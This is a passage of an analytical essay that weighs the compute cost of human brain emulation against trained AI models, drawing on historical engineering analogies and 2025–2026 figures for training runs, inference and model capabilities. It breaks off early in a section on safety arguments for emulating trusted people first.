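A generic emulation might need much more education, because it wouldn't have any one person's memories. If it had to grow up from infancy, a 32-year upbringing at 10^18 FLOP/s would use as much compute as T, so skipping training would save nothing even if scanning were free. The upbringing would also take more than six years if, as djbinder estimates, current hardware could run an emulation at no more than about five times human speed.

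### Learning from less data

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that people learn languages from much less data than AI models need, and suggests that a better understanding of how brains compute could improve AI.

An accurate emulation that could learn would share this advantage, because it would copy both the brain's wiring and the rules by which the wiring changes. This would be useful when examples are scarce, such as when learning how a particular company works. A frozen emulation would benefit only from what the person had already learned.

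But learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less compute. The emulated child in the calculation above hears and reads only what a human child does, yet its education uses as much compute as the training run, because the computer has to simulate a whole brain for every second of learning.

An AI system built on brain-like learning rules might avoid most of this training compute. If it ran at 10^15 FLOP/s and learned from experience as efficiently as a person does, its training would take only a thousandth of the T in the example. A single emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s would then lose its compute advantage after running for 12 days, even if scanning added nothing to its total.

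Sandberg and Bostrom note that AI would benefit if researchers could simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system. An emulation project has to work out at least some of these rules before it can test an emulation of a complete mouse brain, let alone a human one. AI developers could try the rules without waiting for a human brain scan, so the project might lose its advantage before it had built its first human emulation.

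The brain's learning rules might not work well outside a brain. They may depend on wiring that evolution provides at birth, or on details that a simpler network leaves out. Neuroscience has also contributed little to AI in recent decades. An appendix to djbinder's post sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to the study of the brain. Only the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that became standard for recognising images had a strong connection, and both date from before 1990. But this record is weak evidence about what would happen if researchers discovered how the brain learns, because AI developers have never had those rules.

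## Engineered designs and copies of organisms in the history of technology

Nobody has built a brain emulation, so people often argue from the history of technology instead of from estimates of the compute one would need. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and solar panels capture energy from sunlight without chlorophyll. If engineers can usually achieve a function with fewer resources by designing their own solution than by copying an organism, then machine learning should need less compute than a brain emulation.

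Whether an engineered design needs fewer resources depends on what it is compared with, and people tend to pick the wrong comparison. Most published figures compare an aeroplane with an albatross. A brain emulation is an engineer's copy of an organism, so the relevant comparison is between an aeroplane and a machine that flaps its wings.

### Flapping machines and fixed wings

Flying machines that copied birds came before engineered designs. *da Vinci Ornithopter*, an account of flapping machines by the Wings of History air museum, reports that in 1841 an ironsmith named Manojlo jumped from a roof with a flapping device and survived because he landed in a heap of snow. Small models did better. In France, Jobert flew a rubber-powered bird in 1871, and a model that Gustave Trouvé built in 1890, which used gunpowder charges to beat its wings, flew 210 feet.

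A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward. In the early nineteenth century, George Cayley proposed separating the two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift, an engine for thrust and a tail for control, as How Things Started recounts. Otto Lilienthal, who had studied how birds fly, built gliders in the 1890s that could carry a person. Wonders of World Aviation reports that these and other gliders did so much better than anything before them that many inventors gave up flapping. But when the Wright brothers flew with fixed wings and propellers in 1903, other builders were still seriously considering helicopters and flapping wings, according to University of Houston's *Powering Aeroplanes*.

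Sergey Shkarayev, an aerospace engineer quoted in Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight*, thinks propellers succeeded where flapping wings did not because flapping is too complex to copy easily, while the propeller is a simple device that birds never had. An engine-driven flapping machine didn't make a long flight with a person aboard until 1942, 39 years after the engineers' own design, the propeller-driven airplane, first flew. Flapping machines never became a practical way to travel.

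Aeroplanes compare much less well with the animals themselves. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines on distance travelled per unit of energy, and on that distance multiplied by the flyer's weight. The table shows seven of the eleven flyers.

| Flyer | Weight × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
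|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 0.0078 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

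When efficiency accounts for weight as well as distance per kilojoule, the albatross is two to eight times as efficient as the 747, the best of the machines, and several machines beat the butterfly. On distance per kilojoule alone, the butterfly beats the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000, mostly because of size. A 747 weighs about 500 million times as much as a butterfly, so it travels less far on the same energy. Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded in *Flights of wonder* that evolution had mostly won.

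The Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than the albatross, by the middle estimates. It was still a major achievement because it carried a person, which no bird can do. Eighty-six years later, the 747-400 had narrowed the gap to about a factor of four. Engineers built a useful flying machine long before an efficient one, and they still haven't matched the albatross's efficiency.

AI Impacts' list has no flapping machines, so it can't show whether a copy of a flying animal would have used more energy than an aeroplane. AI Impacts also treats its results as weak evidence, since the sample is small and nobody designed these flyers purely to save energy.

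### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, drew a different lesson from flight. He was responding to people who expect transformative AI to take a long time because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He thinks these properties are almost no evidence either way, because evolution would have produced them even if a much simpler design could do the same work.

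The brain would look just as intricate as it does now even if a plain neural network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, could match its abilities. Evolution couldn't have used such a network. A brain that size would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably die before reaching adulthood. Clever modules and built-in instincts suit an animal better, and evolution had millions of generations to find them.

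Kokotajlo's evidence from flight is a graph of engine power per kilogram over time. Engines matched bird muscle at about the time the first aeroplanes flew, as he had guessed before collecting the data. He concludes that the aeroplane was invented in that decade because of progress in engines, though the Wrights' insight and experiments explain why they were the ones to invent it. People at the time didn't understand how birds soared or steered, but this didn't delay them for long once they had enough power. For AI, the equivalent threshold would be the lifetime anchor.

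The graph is suggestive, but one aircraft in AI Impacts' table complicates it. The Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel in 1979 powered by one cyclist, and Kokotajlo himself estimates that human muscle delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. The designs and materials of 1903 needed roughly the power per kilogram of birds, but better ones needed far less, so matching birds was not a physical requirement for flight. A compute threshold based on the brain could similarly fall as algorithms improve.

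Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence and wants somebody to check whether flight is typical. He also says a good argument for long timelines would have to show both that AI needs some particular property of the brain and that developers won't find a way to get it soon after they have enough compute. His example of such a property is learning from little data. He thinks one could build a respectable argument on it, but suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about the energy efficiency of birds.

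Kokotajlo expects the simple engineered design to use *more* of the key resource than a copy would, and to arrive early because that resource becomes plentiful. His argument bears on the last factor of 300 between emulation and functional estimates, which depends on whether a program can ignore the detailed behaviour of single neurons. If he is right, the intricacy of neurons is a poor reason to think that intelligence requires that intricacy. This would remove an argument for the higher estimate, but it would not show that the lower one is enough.

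### Solar cells and chess programs

Solar cells are engineers' best result in a direct comparison with an organism. Most crops store only 1 or 2% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, and the theoretical maximum for a plant is about 5 or 6%. Bell Labs' first practical silicon cell converted about 6% in 1954, and ordinary panels now exceed 20%. Panels produce electricity rather than sugar, but converting that electricity to fuel at 40% efficiency would still store 8% of the sunlight's energy.

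Dye-sensitised solar cells partly copy photosynthesis, using a coloured molecule that absorbs light and passes on an electron, much as chlorophyll does. Their efficiency was about 7% in 1991 and has roughly doubled since, but silicon cells, which were not modelled on leaves, reach about 27% in the laboratory.

Plants are far easier to produce than solar panels. A leaf builds itself out of air and water, and the fastest-growing water plants can double in half a day. A solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

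Chess allows a cleaner comparison than flight because a program that imitated human players and one built to the engineers' own design could run on the same hardware. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and engineer, spent years on Pioneer, a program meant to choose moves as a grandmaster does, by examining a few promising lines. It never played a complete game. Other programmers designed their programs to search as many positions as possible. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while a person examines a few at most.

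Search on this scale became affordable mainly because hardware became cheaper. Christiano compared chess programs in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay and estimated the saving from modern hardware at far more than 1,000 times, against about 50 times for software. Deep Blue and the Wright Flyer both used a great deal of something that had recently become cheap.

A model of human chess players is better than a strong chess engine for predicting people's moves, though the engine is better for finding good ones. Maia, a neural network from 2020, learned from online games to predict the next move of a player at a given rating. It is right about half the time, more often than a strong engine set to play at a lower level.

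### Christiano's ratios

Cotra needed to know how an AI system's compute would compare with a brain's. Christiano collected precedents by comparing designed artefacts with the biological parts that do similar work, and estimated each difference in powers of ten.

| Designed artefact | Measure | Compared with the evolved version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
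| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to pay back its energy | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to pay back its energy | 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
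| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |

Christiano thought the typical artefact was 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than its biological counterpart, and that manufacturing added a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He was struck by how small and consistent the gap seemed.

The individual entries are very rough. For dialysis, Christiano guessed that kidneys use energy in proportion to their weight, which gave half a watt. But kidneys are among the organs that use the most energy for their weight, and they take about 8% of the body's resting energy, or 6 watts. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts, which makes it roughly 30 times worse than kidneys, rather than 1,000 times worse. The manufacturing figures convert an artefact's price into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which assumes that the whole price pays for energy. For chemical storage, his own calculation gives a factor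 of about 1,700, more than ten times the figure in his table.

The entry for computing has a bigger problem, since it relies on the functional estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the number Cotra wanted to adjust. Under that estimate, the brain is 300 times as efficient as a V100. Christiano reduced this factor to between 10 and 100 because the chip moves more data per FLOP and uses more digits than a brain probably needs.

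The ratio between evolution and engineering changes over time. If it were steady, one could apply it to AI without knowing how AI will work. The table repeats Christiano's calculation, without his reduction, for the H100 and an older chip that he also mentions.

| Chip | Year | FLOP/s per watt | Brain's advantage at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeron | 2000 | 2.5×10^7 | 2 million times |
| V100 | 2017 | 1.7×10^11 | 300 times |
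| H100 | 2022 | 1.4×10^12 | 35 times |

The H100's figure is its peak speed, while Christiano credited the V100 with less than half of its peak speed. If both chips were measured the same way, the last ratio would be nearer 80. By either measure, chips gained a factor of more than 20,000 on the brain in 22 years, while aircraft took most of a century to gain a factor of about 14 on the albatross. If the gaps close at such different speeds, they could all be the same size at any given time only by coincidence, and I see no reason to expect that coincidence in 2020.

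Cotra's tenfold allowance was smaller than Christiano's typical gap. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, she settled on it after also comparing AI systems with animals. A program that played StarCraft used about as much compute as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive. Alexander reasonably asked which abilities were being compared.

A later comparison, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, compared bees with image classifiers at learning new categories from a few examples. The classifiers came out ahead by a factor of about 1,000. One commenter thought the test favoured the classifiers and guessed "wildly" that a transformative model would need 20 times less compute than a human brain. That is 5×10^13 FLOP/s, 200 times less than Cotra's figure. The bee comparison is more relevant to this question than the kidney comparison, and it suggests the opposite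 conclusion.

### Where biology still wins

Insulin is the best-known case of engineers doing better by using an organism. Chemists synthesised it in the 1960s, but the process took around 200 steps and yielded very little, so people with diabetes went on injecting insulin from pigs and cows. In 1978 researchers put the human gene into bacteria, which made the hormone, and the product reached patients in 1982.

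Industrial enzymes have a similar history. Manufacturers used to make acrylamide, a raw material for plastics, with a copper catalyst at around 100°C. In 1985 the Japanese company Nitto switched to bacteria with an enzyme that catalyzes the same reaction near room temperature.

In both successes, the engineers kept a working part inside a living cell, which already had everything the part needed, rather than rebuilding a biological mechanism from other materials. An emulation recreates the brain's mechanisms in silicon, so these cases offer little support for it. They are better precedents for growing neurons in a dish and using them.

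Insulin resembles brain emulation in one way. Patients needed a molecule that fits the human insulin receptor, so a completely different design was unlikely to work. Someone who wants to preserve a particular person's memories also needs something close to the original, so the success of aeroplanes, which don't closely copy birds, isn't relevant to that goal.

The brain runs on 20 watts, while the 20,000 to 40,000 H100s that an emulation might occupy would draw 14 to 28 megawatts, around a million times as much. People sometimes offer the brain's efficiency as a reason to copy it, but that efficiency comes from its physical construction, which an emulation on ordinary chips does not copy. Flapping machines had a similar problem, since they copied the bird's motion without its muscle. Neuromorphic chips try to copy the brain's construction as well, and would be the better choice for anyone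 mainly concerned with energy.

### Copying parts and borrowing principles

Artificial neural networks are hard to classify as either engineered designs or copies of organisms. Their inventors borrowed the brain's simple connected units and its way of learning by changing the strength of connections, but left out spikes, ion channels and nearly everything else. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* compares this to the Wrights, who studied birds and kept the wing but not the feathers. On that view, the aeroplane is itself partly a copy of a gliding bird.

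Whether modern AI counts as a success for copying biology depends on whether neural networks are classed as copies or as engineers' own work. James Marshall, who studies bee brains, told Fortune (2022) that AI would have advanced faster if researchers had borrowed more from biology. Bees navigate and avoid collisions with only about a million neurons. Aircraft designers still take ideas from birds. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews one example, the tiny grooves on feathers that reduce drag. But designers add such features to aeroplanes rather than returning to flapping wings.

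Borrowing a principle from an organism is easier than copying the organism, because an engineer can leave out whatever the new material does badly, while a copy has to include it. This is the most useful lesson for emulation from this history. For example, brain models on ordinary chips lose time moving data.

### How far the record reaches

The cases are not a random sample, partly because people remember designs that worked, such as aeroplanes. Christiano left out most of the liver's functions because nobody understood them well enough to replicate them, and he noted that some artificial organs don't exist because a version 100 times less efficient than the natural organ would be useless. His list therefore misses some of the cases where evolved designs most outperform engineered ones. It also misses radio and the wheel, which have hardly any counterparts in living things.

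The choice of measure alone can decide the result, as the butterfly shows. The satirical essay *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* marks aircraft down for flapping too slowly. For AI, the fair measure depends on the buyer. A company that wants software written will care about the cost of the finished work, which depends only partly on FLOP/s.

In flight, solar cells and chess, engineers' own designs have done better than copies of organisms. If these were independent cases drawn at random, a standard rule for small samples (add one to the successes and two to the trials) would give a four-in-five chance that the next case goes the same way. They weren't drawn at random, so that estimate is too high. It also covers only which design wins, not whether the margin is a factor of 2 or 2,000. Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors, that one process's use of resources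 is a poor guide to another's, applies equally to ratios borrowed from other technologies. Counts of synapses and chips are much better evidence about the margin.

The historical record also contains no real emulation. The builders of flapping machines copied the beat of a wing but not its muscle fibres, and Botvinnik copied what he believed grandmasters do. These were loose imitations by people who only partly understood the original, and many failed for that reason. Hanson argues that porting a brain wouldn't require such understanding if the copy were exact enough, but nobody has yet shown this for a whole animal, not even the roundworm.

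## Today's AI models measured against both brain estimates

Developers have trained hundreds of large AI models, and outsiders can estimate how much compute many of them used, so these models are better evidence about machine learning than aeroplanes or artificial kidneys are. One can compare a model's training compute with the computation a brain performs during a human upbringing, and the computation per second of a running model with that of a working brain.

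### When training runs passed a lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain would perform in 32 years. It is 10^24 FLOP for a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^27 FLOP at 10^18 FLOP/s, and 10^31 FLOP at 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing a model's training compute by the 10^9 seconds in 32 years gives the speed of a brain that would perform the same number of operations in that time.

Few developers publish their training totals. If they publish the model's size and the amount of text, the usual estimate is:

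training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Two of the six FLOP go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust each parameter. For more secretive companies, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or else from benchmark scores. When it tried the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

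| Model | Date | Training FLOP | Brain speed with the same 32-year total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10^23 | 3×10^14 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.5×10^15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 2×10^16 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 5×10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^17 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 10^17 |

Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP around the start of 2022. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which gives 8.6×10^23 FLOP, just under 10^24. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, used about 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

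No known training run has reached 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about half that. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run should have reached 10^27 FLOP in December 2025. But the event-driven count of an emulation's arithmetic was 4.7×10^17 FLOP/s, which adds up to 4.7×10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, almost exactly the compute used to train Grok-3.

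Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. His statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

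In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP to train, and that a run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27. If he is right, a training run will pass 10^27 FLOP in 2027. An unannounced run may already have done so, since Anthropic has at least three unreleased models from the second half of 2026.

The hardware for a 10^27 FLOP run exists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic, that many H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in 20 days.

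They would need more than 500 years for 10^31. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, one would reach 10^31 in late 2031 or in 2032, depending on whether the count starts from Grok 4 or from Nesov's guess for January 2027. That run would cost $14 trillion at present rental prices. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so six more years would cut the cost to about $1.3 trillion. That is still more than the AI industry's entire capital spending today, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $1 trillion a year, so growth will probably slow before a run reaches 10^31.

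PaLM was far from able to do a person's job, so one lifetime of brain compute at 10^15 FLOP/s was too little for the methods of 2022. Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP allowed for this, but it now looks too high for a good deal of skilled work, because the Claude models trained with under 10^26 FLOP used fewer than 100 lifetimes of compute at 10^15 FLOP/s, and less than a tenth of one lifetime at 10^18 FLOP/s.

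These totals cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Cannell's scaling argument

Jacob Cannell made a bolder claim about training compute in 2022. He argued that it largely determines intelligence, in brains and artificial networks alike:

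P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each cycle, T is the number of cycles during training or growing up, and P is their product. Cannell expects capability to rise in proportion to P among systems with reasonably efficient designs. He tested this on eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks. The table shows ten of these 17 systems.

| System | Training compute (operations) | Abilities |
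|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Simple behaviour |
| Honeybee | 10^17 | Navigation, foraging |
| AlexNet | 5×10^17 | Sorting photographs |
| AlphaGo | 5×10^20 | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2×10^21 | Hunting, play |
| Raven | 2×10^22 | Tool use, planning |
| VPT | 5×10^22 | Playing Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Language |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |

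Cannell concluded that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2032. He acknowledged that this might take new algorithms as well as more compute. His dates are much closer than Cotra's median of 2052 to what most forecasters now expect.

The order within each group is convincing, but how the brains rank against the networks depends on an assumption about firing rates. Cannell credits each synapse with 100 operations a second, even though he puts the brain's average rate at about one spike per second. He does this because he considers one operation in a sparse network, where few connections are active at any moment, to be worth roughly a hundred in a dense one. Functional estimates count one operation per spike. That count puts a human upbringing at only 2×10^23 operations, less than GPT-3's training, and lowers the totals for all the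 other brains a hundredfold too.

The long-finned pilot whale is a problem for the theory because its cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number, and may also have more synapses. Cannell replies that the whale matures about 50% faster than people do and that the open ocean offers little to learn from. Faster maturity alone probably isn't enough to bring the whale's total below ours. The ocean environment may well explain the rest, but the formula doesn't include it.

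Recent AI models fit it loosely at best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Better algorithms also bring a threefold gain each year, or about 700-fold over six years, so P alone isn't enough to rank a 2020 model against a 2026 one.

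It is also unclear how to measure a model's capabilities. AI companies often track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

Training compute is a good guide to the difference between a worm and a person, which is 14 orders of magnitude on Cannell's scale. The best models of 2026 are within a factor of ten of one another, and training compute is a poor guide to differences that small.

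### What a running model uses

For each token it reads or writes, a language model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a total. Epoch AI counts the multiplication and the addition as one FLOP each, so a model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many models is only some of them. DeepSeek's open-weight V3 models, released in 2024 and 2025, have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion per token.

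Rounded up to 40 billion, at 50 tokens a second, that gives:

2 × 4×10^10 × 50 = 4×10^12 FLOP/s

This is 250 times below the functional estimate and 250,000 times below 10^18.

The sum leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a standard design, this takes about 4 × layers × width FLOP for every earlier token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 needs about 2 million FLOP per earlier token. This adds very little after 1,000 tokens, but after 100,000 tokens attention takes more than twice as much arithmetic as the parameters do. Many developers use designs that reduce this.

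The largest commercial models are probably bigger than DeepSeek's. Nesov's revised guess for some of Anthropic's Opus models is 450 billion active parameters. Users can also run many attempts at once and keep the best. The table assumes 50 tokens a second for each attempt.

| Case | FLOP/s | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion active parameters, short text | 4×10^12 | 250 times below |
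| The same, with 100,000 earlier tokens | 1.4×10^13 | 70 times below |
| The same, with a million earlier tokens | 1.0×10^14 | 10 times below |
| 450 billion active parameters, short text | 4.5×10^13 | 22 times below |
| 40 billion, 100,000 earlier tokens, 1,000 attempts at once | 1.4×10^16 | 14 times above |

Long reasoning increases a model's total compute more than its compute per second. If the smaller model generates 100,000 reasoning tokens before it answers, it takes about 33 minutes and uses 1.8×10^16 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform that many operations in 18 seconds. A thousand such attempts would use as much compute as the brain does in five hours.

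Compute per task is a fairer comparison than compute per second, which can mislead because a model has no natural working speed. It writes more than ten times as fast as people talk, and reads faster still, because it can process all of a document's tokens together. If it read 100,000 tokens in ten seconds, it would run at 1.8×10^15 FLOP/s, above the functional estimate of 10^15. A person reading the same text at 250 words a minute would need five hours. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 1.8×10^19 FLOP, a thousand times what the model uses.

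### How many workers existing chips could run

The table estimates how many AI workers the world's AI chips could support by dividing the total supply by the number of chips each kind of worker needs. The total, 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, comes from *Largest AI Data Center*, a reposted analysis. Every row except the first assumes that the chips do dense arithmetic at full speed, so the worker counts in those rows are upper limits.

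| One worker | Needs | Workers on 20.2 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation, including memory | 20,000 to 40,000 chips | 500 to 1,000 |
| Emulation, arithmetic only | 10^18 FLOP/s | 20,000 |
| Program at the functional estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 20 million |
| Model with 450 billion active parameters | 4.5×10^13 FLOP/s | 440 million |
| Model with 40 billion active parameters | 4×10^12 FLOP/s | 5 billion |

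The two brain estimates therefore imply very different economies. Chips that could run 20 million programs at 10^15 FLOP/s each could run only about as many emulations as a large secondary school has pupils.

Epoch AI has counted more carefully how many agents could run using current models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from forecasts of how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because a shortage of this memory limits AI chip production. They find that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper limit of nearly two billion if the agents use cheap models.

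According to Li and Bye, the agents could easily work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States combined. But companies also need chips for training and other products, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. FLOP/s may understate the recent increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's newer index also counts memory and the links between chips.

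All of these counts measure hours of running time. Calling an agent a human-equivalent worker assumes that an hour of its work is worth an hour of a person's, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### What the compute has achieved

The strongest result is in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

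Anthropic hasn't said how much compute the proof took, but its length gives a rough minimum. At 15 tokens a line, its 17 million lines come to about 2.6×10^8 tokens. A model with 450 billion active parameters would need 2.3×10^20 FLOP to write them once, as much as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in 64 hours. If Claude produced a thousand times as much text in failed attempts, the total would still be what one brain does in seven years, on a problem mathematicians had worked on for more than a century and a half.

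Models also do well at software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR rated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its scale of task length, near the top of what its tests can measure. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost of each attack at about $1,000. At the rental price used for training runs, $1,000 buys 7×10^20 FLOP, equal to about eight days of a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

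In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Models have also done poorly at inventing things. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they hadn't been exposed to, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human-designed method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

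Outsiders have a harder time judging whether AI speeds up research inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Today's models are weaker still at controlling a body. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built mainly to move limbs, but a healthy adult would expect to do better.

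### Was 10^15 too high?

A program probably needs less than 10^15 FLOP/s to write proofs and code, since today's models do both at somewhere between 4×10^12 and 10^14 FLOP/s per copy. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who did not present 10^15 FLOP/s as a minimum.

The surplus may be smaller than it looks, because a person writing code doesn't use their whole brain. Cannell puts the language areas at about a tenth of the brain, which would be 10^14 FLOP/s. A model with 450 billion active parameters is within about a factor of two of that figure. But proving a theorem surely takes more than the language areas, and nobody knows what fraction to use.

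Another possibility is that 10^15 FLOP/s was about right and that training had to catch up. Nvidia announced the H100, which runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, in 2022, and no program of that year could do a competent office worker's job on one. Since then, models have improved through training and better methods, and little of the improvement has come from using more compute to run them. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, which took 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token. DeepSeek's V3 models are far more capable and use about a fifth as much.

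That history explains why capable AI came later than the hardware to run it, but it isn't evidence for the 10^15 FLOP/s figure. A single copy of a model generating 50 tokens a second would need ten trillion active parameters to use that much compute. No developer has announced a model that large, so nobody has seen what a well-trained one can do.

The failures suggest a third reading, that the tasks models do well are only part of what a brain does. Carlsmith's definition covers every task a human brain can perform, and current models fall short of it in robotics, office work and inventing new methods. On this reading, the evidence supports the functional estimate for some tasks, but the estimate hasn't yet been tested on the others.

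There is weak evidence that a shortage of FLOP/s doesn't explain the abilities today's models lack. If it did, extra running compute should help a great deal, and a thousand parallel attempts already take a small model past 10^15 FLOP/s. But Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains, and the two models that failed Epoch AI's test did so despite its budget for experiments. The evidence is weak because a thousand copies of a small network all contain the same knowledge, while one network a thousand times larger could contain more.

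The third reading fits the results best, and the second accounts for how AI got here. Neither supports 10^18 or 10^22 FLOP/s as the compute that skilled mental work requires. For jobs that models can already do, emulation's compute disadvantage has turned out larger than the functional estimate suggested. An emulation at 4.7×10^17 FLOP/s would use about 10,000 times as many FLOP/s as a model with 450 billion active parameters, and over 100,000 times as many as one with 40 billion. Skipping training also saves less compute than it once seemed to. Compared with a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, such an emulation would use up the savings in less than seven years of running, even if the scan took no compute.

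## What the extra compute means for safety plans that put emulation first

Some people want brain emulations for safety rather than for cheap labour. They would emulate trusted people before, or instead of, building AI much more capable than humans. An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's values, while nobody knows a reliable way to give human values to a model trained from scratch. Compute matters to this plan because other developers don't have to join in, and they could build such AI first if emulation needs more compute.

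### The case for going first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the idea in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of machines far smarter than people. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three possible advantages of emulations over other AI, and Bostrom had doubts about each:

- People understand human minds better than artificial ones. But nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be understandable.
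- Emulations would inherit human values. But that might take a more accurate copy than useful work does, and humans often aren't very nice.
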